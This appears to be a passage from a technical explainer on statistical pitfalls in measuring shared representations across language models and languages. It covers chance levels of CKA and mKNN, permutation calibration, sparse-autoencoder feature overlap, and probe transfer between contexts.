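Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, measured on the inputs themselves. D is the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and grows as the variance spreads out.

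In the earlier example, the activations have one component of variance 100 and 99 components of variance 1. D is 199² / 10,099, or 3.9, so these 100 dimensions count as about four. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.004. If all 100 components had the same variance, it would be 0.09.

The figure of 0.8 for a layer of 4,096 numbers is therefore close to a worst case. If D were 40, the same layer and the same 1,024 inputs would have a chance level of 0.04. But D differs between models and between layers of one model, so the chance level has to be calculated from the activations being studied. A value based on the width alone could be wrong by a factor of 20.

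### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layer a match will appear in. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of a language model with every layer of an image model and reported the highest score. The same kind of search between English and French activations in one 32-layer model can cover 32 × 32, or 1,024, pairs of layers.

If random scores are drawn independently from a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so searching 1,024 layer pairs is equivalent to making fewer than 1,024 independent draws, but the highest score still tends to rise with the number of pairs.

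Searching over many pairs raises the chance level more when there are fewer inputs. For mKNN, the standard deviation of the score under shuffling is roughly 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, if the overlaps of different inputs vary independently. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, a search over 1,000 independent pairs would raise the chance level only from 0.010 to 0.013. With 50 inputs, a more common number in studies of single concepts, it would rise from 0.20 to about 0.26.

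The CKA score that unrelated activations get by chance differs between pairs of layers. It is highest in layers with the largest number of effective dimensions, so a search across layers also tends to select those layers.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure and accounts for the search as well:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing of English and French prompts.
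2. Shuffle the rows of the French table, so that each English prompt is next to a random French one, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in one list and take the 95th percentile, τ.
4. Rescale the true score to (score − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace a negative result with 0.

A perfect match keeps its score of 1, and a score that shuffled data would often reach becomes 0. The researcher also reports a p-value, the fraction of scores in the list that are at least as high as the true score. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

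For the five words from the previous section, there are only 120 ways to pair the English values with the French ones, so we can try every shuffle. In 24 of them, "Tuesday" is paired with its own translation, and CKA is between 0.88 and 1 however the adjectives are paired. In the other 96, CKA is below 0.25.

The true pairing has a CKA of 0.92. Eighteen of the other arrangements score at least as high, so the p-value is 19/120, or 0.16. The 95th percentile is 0.96, above the true score, so the calibrated score is 0. Pairing the one outlier correctly and the adjectives at random would give a similarly high CKA.

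The example also shows why the method uses a percentile rather than the average. The average over all 120 arrangements is 0.25, as the formula for shuffled CKA predicts when D is 1. Subtracting that average and rescaling would give (0.92 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.89, so the match would still look strong.

If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, every shuffle has to include the same search. The researcher applies each shuffle to all the French layers, scores every pair of layers, and keeps only the highest score. The 95th percentile of these highest scores is the new τ. Suppose the best pair has a CKA of 0.60 and its own shuffled scores have a 95th percentile of 0.30. Calibrating that pair alone gives 0.43, but if the highest scores from the shuffled searches have a 95th percentile of 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. In simulations with random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found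 that calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still produced inflated scores.

The test assumes that every pairing would be equally likely if the two tables were unrelated. Clustered inputs break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, 100 from each, and prompts from the same template have similar activations. Two unrelated layers might happen to arrange the ten groups alike. The match would then appear across all 1,000 prompts, although only ten cases are independent. Shuffling individual prompts breaks up the groups and makes the shuffled scores too low, so the coincidence looks significant.

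Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. A researcher can exchange whole templates to test whether the two layers arrange the templates similarly, or shuffle only within each template to test for a relation between the layers that the template doesn't explain.

### Do models converge on one representation?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether different AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. They compare separate models, often one for images and one for text, rather than two contexts inside a single model, but their debate is the most thorough test so far of how much a conclusion can depend on the chance level.

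Huh and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In their analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same world. They argue, among other things, that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so models have fewer ways to differ as they become more general.

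The Platonic Representation Hypothesis reports that more capable language models match image models more closely. It compared the models by mKNN with k = 10, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The highest score was 0.16, and the paper leaves open how close a match that is. The score expected by chance is 0.0098, about one sixteenth as high, so the models do share some structure. But the chance level doesn't tell us how much of the remaining 0.84 is noise.

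Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of image and language models, using permutation calibration. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. For linear CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes similarity, measured on a smaller set of models, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models are converging only on which inputs are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

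A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs measures how closely the models match in the distances between close neighbours. Its raw scores were near 1.0, but after calibration they were about 0, and for most pairs of models the match was indistinguishable from chance.

Calibration reduced the trend in CKA but did not show that the models were unrelated. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. The calibrated correlation of 0.45 is about half the original, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the convergence "largely disappears" seems too strong.

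### Larger sets of inputs

*Back into Plato's Cave* questions the evidence from neighbours too. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and some are not very similar to the original. Two models may share these neighbours only because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, an image model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

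As the set of pictures and captions grew from 1,024 to 15 million candidates, the overlap at k = 10 between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The link between a language model's ability and its match with the image model also disappeared at a million candidates. When k was instead 1 per cent of the candidates, the overlap stayed stable and the link returned.

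Dividing each score by its chance level would have hidden this fall. The score of 0.135 is about 14 times chance, while the score of 0.008, among 15 million candidates, is about 12,000 times chance. The ratio is useful for showing that a relation exists but is a poor measure of how much two models share.

The paper also compares the match between image and language models with the score that two good image models reach with each other, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. On a standard set of labelled photographs, the match reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling by calibrated CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. The broad categories that dominate CKA match better than the full order of distances. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference.

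*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, agrees that neighbour overlap depends on the size of the set, but interprets the fall in overlap on larger sets differently. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the same formula tests agreement over shorter distances. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The median overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights hardly changed.

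Both interpretations fit these results. The larger set makes the test finer, and two copies of one model pass it but image and language models don't. Scores from sets of different sizes can be compared only when k/n is similar, and even then the reply found differences of up to 19 per cent when k was 1.

### When calibration removes a real trend

The same reply argues that Gröger and colleagues' correction could have removed the trend in CKA. They calibrated the maximum over all pairs of layers, but the chance level of CKA differs from pair to pair. In shuffled data, the maximum usually comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, so these layers determine τ. The highest score in the unshuffled data may come from other layers, whose chance level is much lower.

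Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a τ of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.60, but one of its layers has so many effective dimensions that τ is 0.45, which gives a calibrated score of 0.27. The larger model has a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score, even if the best-matching layers in both models have a chance level near zero. The p-values are still valid, but the calibrated scores no longer rank the models by how well their best layers match.

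The reply tested this on four families of language models. It measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and best CKA, averaged over image models.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, so the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the direction of the calibrated trend did not change in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

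This is a good reason to choose the layer before looking at the scores, but it is weaker evidence that models converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depended on whether extreme activation values were cut off. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, they were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with this step, which Huh and colleagues had used, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it.

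Neither side fully explains the results for debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01. But debiased CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect it. In the reply's four families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. The two papers computed the trend differently, one across all models and the other within families, which could explain different starting values but not why calibration had a large effect in only one paper.

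### Ordering the criteria from weak to strong

According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the studies reached different conclusions partly because they tested criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists the criteria from weakest to strongest, assuming that no two distances are equal.

| What must match exactly | Score that would then be perfect |
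|---|---|
| The k nearest neighbours of each input | mKNN at that k |
| The order of all other inputs by distance from each input | mKNN at every k |
| The order of all distances between inputs | RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks |
| All distances, up to one overall scale | Linear CKA |
| All distances | Procrustes distance without rescaling |

The idealised form of the Platonic hypothesis concerns the bottom row, but most of the evidence for it concerns the top row. The Aristotelian hypothesis covers only the top row. A model could meet the third criterion and fail the fourth if it stretched long distances more than short ones without changing their order. The reply tested whether such stretching could explain the differences between image and language models. In the typical pair, stretching explained about 0.1 per cent or less of the discrepancy beyond what a simple linear adjustment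 explained, so the order of distances also differs between these models.

The criterion in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* does not fit on this line. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that join all the inputs with the least total length. Models that rank all distances in the same order must have the same tree, but models with the same k nearest neighbours can have different trees. The overlap between trees grew with model size, which the paper treats as evidence of shared global structure. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The reply found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those the models shared, so the overlap mostly repeated mKNN with k = 1.

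The ordering holds for exact agreement but not for partial scores. CKA belongs to a stronger criterion than mKNN, yet the five words had a CKA of 0.92 and an mKNN of 0.

### Significant matches without a shared concept

A permutation test can show that two sets of activations are related, but not that they share the concept the researcher has in mind, because any property that translation preserves can produce a significant result.

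Suppose 500 prompts ask about cooking words and 500 about finance words, and a layer holds a single number, +1 for cooking and −1 for finance, in both languages. CKA is 1 for the true pairing and averages 0.001 over shuffles, and the p-value is as low as the number of shuffles allows. The calibrated score is also 1, although the layer contains nothing about opposites or synonyms. Length can have the same effect, since long English texts usually have long French translations. If activations vary with length in both languages, the true pairing will score higher than the shuffled ones.

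With many inputs, even a very small similarity can be statistically significant. The standard deviation of debiased CKA under shuffling is about 1.4/n, so with 10,000 inputs a score of 0.001 would be about seven standard deviations above chance.

Researchers can make the test more informative by restricting the shuffles. If they exchange French prompts only with others of the same topic and similar length, the shuffled pairs still match in topic and length, so a score that came only from those properties falls to 0 after calibration. To test for the concept of opposites, they could use two prompts for each word, one asking for its opposite and one for a synonym. Each shuffle would pick half the words at random and swap each word's two French prompts. Every pair would still share the same query word, so a layer that recorded only the word would score the same before and after the swaps.

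If a layer recorded the requested relation in both languages, its score would drop after the swaps. That drop would support the arrangement claim for the relation itself, but not the direction claim, because the first invented model would also pass this test.

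## Counting shared features

Counting shared features tests the direction claim more closely than CKA or neighbour overlap, which compare only patterns. If one dictionary breaks both English and French activations into features, a researcher can count how many features are active for both a paragraph and its translation.

The usual score is the overlap fraction, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard formula used earlier for neighbours:

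IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of features active in the English text, and B is the set active in the French text. The numerator is the number of features in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one.

### Reading an overlap fraction

IoU is usually lower than the share of features that two texts have in common. Suppose each paragraph activates 1,000 features and half of them are the same. The two sets have 500 features in common and 1,500 in total, so the IoU is 1/3. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction s of their members,

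IoU = s / (2 − s)

An IoU of 0.5 therefore means that each set shares two thirds of its members with the other.

Two sets of different sizes can't have an IoU of 1. If an English paragraph activates 1,000 features and its French translation activates 4,000, the IoU is at most 1,000/4,000, or 0.25, even if the French text activates every English feature. The sizes could differ because the model splits French words into more tokens, or because the dictionary has more features for one language. A researcher should report the sizes of both sets and, if they differ much, also divide the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set. In this example, that score would be 1 if every English feature were shared.

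Chance produces some overlap too. Two random sets of 3,000 features from a dictionary of 30,000 share about 300 (3,000 × 3,000 / 30,000) out of 5,700 distinct features, so their IoU is about 0.05. Real dictionaries also contain features that are active in nearly every text. If both sets include the same 500 of these, and the other 2,500 features in each set are drawn at random from the remaining 29,500, about 212 more match by chance. The IoU is then 712/5,288, or about 0.13, even though the texts have nothing particular in common. No formula can predict how many such features a dictionary has, so the researcher has to measure the chance level on unrelated texts.

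### Translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known measurement of this kind is the one that Lindsey and colleagues made on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had four steps:

1. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate each one into French and Chinese.
2. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded every feature that was active on at least one token.
3. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they computed the IoU of the two sets.
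4. They computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The baseline of unrelated paragraphs controls for features that are active in almost any text but, like an unrestricted shuffle, it doesn't control for topic. Names and numerals, which often look the same in English and French, could also raise a translation's overlap above this baseline. Comparing each paragraph with a different one on the same topic would show how much of the overlap depends on what the paragraph says.

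The overlap is low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the hypothesis that early layers assemble fragments of words into meanings and late layers turn meanings back into words of a particular language. The increase in overlap over a smaller model was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. This strengthens the result because shared spelling, which can raise the overlap between English and French, can hardly do so between languages with different scripts.

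Anthropic's public summary says the larger model shares "more than twice the proportion" of features, but gives no figures. A doubled IoU would not mean that the shared proportion had doubled. For two sets of equal size, a rise in IoU from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the shared fraction of each set from 0.33 to 0.57, which is 1.7 times as much. The chance level matters more. If unrelated paragraphs scored 0.05 in the smaller model and 0.25 in the larger one, translations would exceed them by 0.15 in both, and the doubling would reflect only an increase in features that are active everywhere. Each model also needs its own dictionary, so some of the difference between the models may come from the dictionaries.

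A paragraph contains many concepts, and one IoU covers all of them. A score of 0.4 could occur whether "opposite" is fully shared or not shared at all. To measure a single concept, a researcher could find the features that are active when an English prompt asks for the opposite of a word but not when it asks for a synonym, do the same in French, and compute the IoU of these two much smaller sets. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions on antonym features also concern a single concept, but they are a different kind of evidence.

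### Passage length

Overlap can increase with passage length without any shared meaning, because the set of features active anywhere in a passage grows as the passage gets longer. Suppose each feature has a 0.1 per cent chance of being active on any token, independently of the others. About 2 per cent of the dictionary will be active somewhere in a passage of 20 tokens, 18 per cent in one of 200 tokens and 63 per cent in one of 1,000. Two unrelated passages would have an IoU of 0.01 at 20 tokens, 0.10 at 200 and 0.46 at 1,000.

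Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee at Anthropic found that the overlap between translations rises with length, and they considered two explanations. Spurious or irrelevant activations might dominate the score, or the model might build up a fuller representation, common to both languages, as it reads. To distinguish between these, they took paired English and French paragraphs and compared the first sentences across the two languages, then the last sentences. First and last sentences have about the same average length, so spurious activations should affect both equally.

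The last sentences overlapped more than the first, but among unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Both results favour the second explanation, since a model that has read more of a text should represent it more specifically. But they don't show how much of the rise in whole-paragraph scores this explains, and the accumulation of active features could still account for part of it. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

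The activations on a passage's last sentence also contain information about the earlier sentences. The features active on two last sentences may therefore overlap because the passages share a subject, even if the last sentences themselves have little to do with it. Anyone who reports an IoU should state the length of the passages and use unrelated passages of the same length as the baseline.

### Cut-offs and activation strength

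A feature can be active strongly or barely at all, and IoU treats both cases alike. Suppose an English prompt and its French translation activate eight features between them, with these strengths:

| Feature | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 8 | 6 |
| Size | 6 | 4 |
| Quotation mark | 2 | 2 |
| English text | 4 | 0 |
| French text | 0 | 4 |
| Weak feature 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weak feature 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
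| Weak feature 3 | 0 | 0.4 |

If every strength above zero counts as active, three of the eight features are shared and the IoU is 0.38. With a cut-off of 1, the weak features drop out and the IoU is 3/5, or 0.60. With a cut-off of 3, the quotation mark feature also drops out and the IoU is 2/4, or 0.50.

A weighted version avoids the cut-off by using the strengths themselves:

weighted IoU = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

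Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of feature i in English and French. In the example, the score is 12/24.9, or 0.48, and the weak features hardly affect it.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) scored how evenly each feature in several models activated across five languages. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the score jumped in the last layer. They traced the jump to features with very small activations, which had little effect on how well the dictionary rebuilt the model's computation but a large effect on the score.

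Weighting has its own drawback, because the score then depends on overall activation strength. If French activated exactly the same features as English at half the strength, the weighted IoU would be 0.5. Harrasse and colleagues found that groups of features relevant to a task were more active in English than in the other languages. Scaling both languages to the same total strength removes this effect but also hides a difference that might explain why the model performs worse in French.

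Measures based on strength can also make a shared feature look specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each feature for French by subtracting its average strength across nine other languages from its average strength in French. A feature with strength 10 in both French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages would score 10 − 10/9, or 8.9, close to the 10 it would score if it were active only in French. In six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

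### Paraphrases as a ceiling

Even two English texts with the same meaning don't activate exactly the same features. A realistic ceiling for the overlap between a paragraph and its translation is therefore the overlap between the paragraph and a paraphrase in the same language. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the overlap for paraphrases.

The paraphrase should change as much of the wording as possible, or the ceiling will mostly measure repeated words. One way to produce it is to translate the paragraph into French and have a different translator put it back into English. The researcher should do the same for French paragraphs, since the ceiling may differ between languages. Each paraphrase should be about as long as its original.

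Two English paraphrases also share features that have to do with English itself, such as those for English articles and word endings. A French translation can't share these, even if the model represents every concept in the same way in both languages. To separate language from meaning, a researcher can compare unrelated English paragraphs as well. Suppose every paragraph activates 1,000 features:

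| Pair of paragraphs | Features in common | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| English and English paraphrase | 750 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated, both English | 450 | 0.29 |
| English and French translation | 500 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated, English and French | 250 | 0.14 |

The translation's IoU is 42 per cent of the way from that of the unrelated English–French pair to that of the paraphrase. But shared meaning adds 300 features when both texts are English and 250 when one is French, so about 83 per cent of the overlap due to meaning remains after translation. The 42 per cent measures how similar the model's total activity is, while the 83 per cent is closer to what people mean by shared concepts. The 83 per cent is still approximate, because a paraphrase keeps some of the original words and a translation keeps names and numerals.

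### How the dictionary affects the count

Features depend on the dictionary as well as the model, so two researchers who study the same activations with different dictionaries can get different overlaps.

The IoU depends partly on the dictionary's size, because a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Suppose a small dictionary has a single "opposite" feature that is active in both English and French, so the IoU for this concept is 1. A larger dictionary, applied to the same model activations, might split it into "opposite in English" and "opposite in French". The IoU would then fall to 0, even if the two new features had almost the same direction. If the larger dictionary instead split it into "opposite of a size word" and "opposite of a temperature word", both new features could be active in both languages, and the IoU would stay at 1.

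A dictionary that is too small can make features look shared across contexts when they aren't. In the earliest layers of their models, Harrasse and colleagues found features that responded mainly to one token but were also active for unrelated tokens. They suggest that about 28,000 features were too few for five languages, so some features were used for more than one thing. These features looked more multilingual when the researchers counted all activations than when they counted only the strongest.

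Dictionary size also affects how useful the features are. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on features from dictionaries of different sizes for the Gemma 2 models. Average scores on their safety-related tasks fell as the dictionaries got larger, although an earlier study that selected features differently found the opposite. Public dictionaries for these models come in several sizes, so a researcher can recompute the overlap with each one. It also helps to compute the cosine similarity between unmatched English and French features to see whether they have nearly the same direction.

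The measured overlap also depends on the texts used to train the dictionary. A dictionary trained mostly on English has had little chance to learn features common only in Thai. It may rebuild Thai activations from features it learned for other languages, which would raise the overlap, or rebuild them poorly, which would leave much of the Thai text out of the count. Harrasse and colleagues therefore trained their dictionaries on equal amounts of each language. A researcher who must use an existing dictionary can at least report how well it rebuilds the activations for each language.

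English often behaves differently from other languages in these studies, but researchers disagree about why. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that English features are narrower because English dominates the training data of both models and dictionaries. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found few features specific to English and suggests that English is entangled with general concepts. Narrower features would tend to lower English's overlap with other languages, while entanglement would tend to raise it.

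*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), citing work by Paulo and Belrose, states that separately trained dictionaries learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs. An IoU between English and French is still a fair comparison because it applies one dictionary to both languages, but its value may depend on which features that dictionary learned. If three seeds gave IoUs of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.42, a difference of 0.05 between two pairs of languages would mean little. The uncertainty is greater in comparisons between models, such as the one between Claude 3.5 Haiku and its smaller relative, because each model has its own dictionary.

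Another control is to train a dictionary on a copy of the model whose weights are still random. This copy has learned no concepts, but names, numerals and punctuation that appear in both a text and its translation would still produce similar activations. If a text and its translation share more features in this copy than unrelated texts do, the extra overlap comes from the texts and the method.

Some methods also create part of the overlap they measure. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four language models at once and compared it with earlier methods, including SPARC, which selects the active features for a piece of text jointly across all the models. With joint selection, SPARC's feature strengths correlated more highly across models than the new method's did. When features were selected separately for each model, the new method had the higher correlation, so part of SPARC's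 score had come from the joint selection. A study of languages should likewise select features separately for each language.

### Features that are active on almost any text

Wong and colleagues looked for features that identify a language, using Llama 3.1 8B and a public dictionary of its features. They began with the features active in each of 100 sentences in that language. Many of these were active in all languages and appeared to respond to things like punctuation and whitespace.

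To remove features that don't depend on meaning, the researchers generated strings of random tokens about as long as the sentences. A feature active in every random string is unlikely to depend on what a sentence means. Nearly all the features active in every sentence of a language were also active in every random string, and removing them left fewer than five per language.

Counting the original features would have shown almost complete overlap between any two of the languages. The count would be correct but would give no evidence about shared concepts, because a feature for "opposite" is active in only some sentences of any language.

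The same filter can make an ordinary IoU more informative. Suppose two translations each activate 3,000 features and share 1,000, for an IoU of 0.20. If 500 of the shared features are active on almost any text, removing them leaves 500 shared features out of 4,500, for an IoU of 0.11. Removing such features from the two random sets described earlier reduces their IoU from 0.13 to 0.04. Reporting the score with and without these features shows how much they contribute to it.

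### How evenly a feature is active across languages

IoU compares one text with another. Harrasse and colleagues instead asked, for each feature, how evenly it is active across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They took 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, divided equally among the languages, and counted a feature as active in a sequence if it was active on at least one token. If p_l is the fraction of a feature's active sequences that are in language l, its entropy score is

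H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. A feature whose activity is split equally between two languages scores 0.43. One with 60 per cent of its activity in English and 10 per cent in each of the others scores 0.76, so a feature can score fairly high even when most of its activity is in English.

The researchers trained models with 12 layers on texts that were 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent English. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In every model, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

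A 12-layer model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, also showed the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need English as an intermediate language to develop features that are active across languages. The paper also calls the pattern a "fundamental architectural property", but all of these models had been trained on several languages. Testing what the architecture does without training would require a model with random weights.

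The entropy score also uses no translations. A feature for commas that is active equally often in all five languages would get a perfect score, as would a feature that is active on every token. The weighting increases the influence of such features in the middle layers. In the late layers it may reduce their influence, because most of the very frequent features in these models were specific to one language. The curve therefore shows where features are active across languages, but not which of them represent shared meanings.

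The paper also reports that 77 to 84 per cent of the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English. But it defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of its active sequences are in that language. A feature can then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its active sequences are in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The reported percentages can't come from this definition as printed, so the entropy scores are safer evidence.

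### 503 features out of two million

Andrylie and colleagues counted 503 "language-shared" features in Llama 3.2 1B. The dictionaries for its 16 layers contain 131,072 features each, or about 2.1 million in total. The 503 features are about 0.02 per cent of that total, but this is not necessarily the proportion of the model's features that languages share.

The number is small mainly because of how the researchers selected features. They kept only features that, in at least one of 15 languages, were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples. The dictionary allows at most 32 active features per token in each layer. Fewer than 320 features per layer can therefore be active on more than 10 per cent of a language's tokens, since 320 × 0.10 = 32. This limit is about 0.2 per cent of the dictionary, and it applies whatever the model has learned. A feature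 for "opposite" would never be selected, because few sentences in any language are about opposites.

Among the features that passed, 540 were specific to one language and 503 were shared by at least two. The shared proportion in the same study is therefore 0.02 per cent or 48 per cent, depending on the denominator. The 48 per cent figure describes very frequent features, which mostly concern grammar and style. It also depends on another cut-off, which counted a feature as shared if its activation rate in a second language was at least half its highest rate. A feature active on 30 per cent of French tokens and 14 per cent of English tokens would count as French only.

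Related languages shared more of these features. English overlapped most with German, the Romance languages overlapped strongly with one another, and Russian overlapped strongly with Bulgarian. One would expect this if the features represent grammar and vocabulary. The dictionary's training texts were mainly in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which could have raised the overlap among those five, but Russian and Bulgarian were not among them.

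### The top 20 features of a classifier

A classifier trained in one language can work in another even when the most important features for the two languages overlap little. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the features of Gemma 2 9B. For each language, they listed its classifier's 20 most important features and computed the IoU with the English list. They also tested the English classifier on the other languages. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier finds with the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

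| Language | IoU of top 20 with English | F1 of English classifier | F1 of classifier trained in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

An IoU of 0.21 between two lists of 20 means they share about seven features. Even the Chinese overlap of 0.06, or about two features, is roughly 100 times the overlap expected between two random lists from the smallest dictionary used, which had 16,384 features. A better baseline would be the overlap between the top 20 features of an English classifier and those of a Chinese classifier for an unrelated task, since some features may be useful for almost any classification.

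The languages with more overlap also had better transfer, and their order was the same in a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Four languages are too few to establish a general relation, but overlap does seem somewhat informative about transfer. The absolute amount of overlap is a poor guide to how well the classifier transfers, though, since the Russian lists share fewer than half of their features and the English classifier still lost only 0.08 on Russian comments.

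The classifier uses thousands of features, and the list includes only 20. Several features may also carry almost the same information, so which of them enters the top 20 can depend on small differences in the data. Even two classifiers trained on different halves of the English comments might have lists that differ considerably. Gallifant and colleagues compare each list with itself, which always gives an IoU of 1. The overlap between the two English halves would be a more useful ceiling. Without it, an IoU of 0.24 between Russian and English could mean that the two languages differ greatly or that they agree about as well as two samples of English.

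## Reading a probe's score in a second context

Gallifant and colleagues measured probe transfer when they tested their English toxicity classifier on other languages. This checks the direction claim more directly than counting features does. If the unchanged probe succeeds in the second context, one direction carries information in both contexts about the property or something correlated with it.

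Neuroscientists use the same method on brain recordings. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes training a classifier on brain activity from one cognitive context and testing it on activity from another, to learn whether a brain region represents information common to both.

### The transfer matrix

A linear probe turns an activation x into a score, w·x + b, and predicts "true" if the score is above zero. The weights w set the direction, and b sets the threshold. Measuring transfer takes four steps:

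1. Choose a layer and train the probe, using only examples from context A.
2. Freeze everything, including w, b and the numbers used to centre and rescale the activations.
3. Run the frozen probe on labelled examples from context B and compute its AUROC.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair of contexts. The results form a matrix with one row per training context and one column per test context. The diagonal holds each probe's score on new examples from its own context.

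Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built such a matrix for unanswerable questions. Two of their six datasets contain maths problems with missing information, two contain passages that lack the answer, and two contain questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we invented mathematics or discovered it. In six language models, the diagonal scores averaged 0.94 to 0.98. Probes transferred between the two maths datasets with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two passage datasets with 0.77 to 0.90. But a probe trained on SelfAware, a dataset of questions that nobody can answer, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets.

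These numbers suggest that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem leaves something out", but the evidence is fragile. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier given only their wording scored 0.94 at telling them apart. When the researchers removed the part of each activation that the wording predicts, transfer to maths rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models.

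Transfer also depended on the layer. Between the maths datasets and one of the passage datasets, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the layers the researchers first selected. When they repeated the selection with two more datasets, the layer changed in three models and the range widened to 0.38–0.94. Kamiński and colleagues make no claim about separate directions.

### Comparing with a probe trained in the second context

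The natural ceiling for a transfer score is the score of a native probe, one trained in context B itself.

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained probes to detect whether a video model has already seen the evidence it needs to answer a question. On an unfamiliar set of videos, a frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.748 and a native probe had 0.832. Guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen probe kept 0.248 of the native probe's 0.332 gain over guessing, or 75 per cent. The paper reports about 90 per cent, which is the ratio of the full scores. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, count only the part of a score above chance, which is the better practice.

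It is also useful to compare the score with that of a probe trained on both contexts together. If this joint probe succeeds, one set of weights can serve both contexts, but they may not share a direction. In the first invented model, where each language has its own number, a joint probe with weights (1, 1, 0) classifies examples in both languages perfectly by adding two separate signals. Testing the joint probe in a third context helps to rule out this explanation, because there is no particular reason to expect weights that combine separate English and French signals to work in Chinese.

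### One-way transfer

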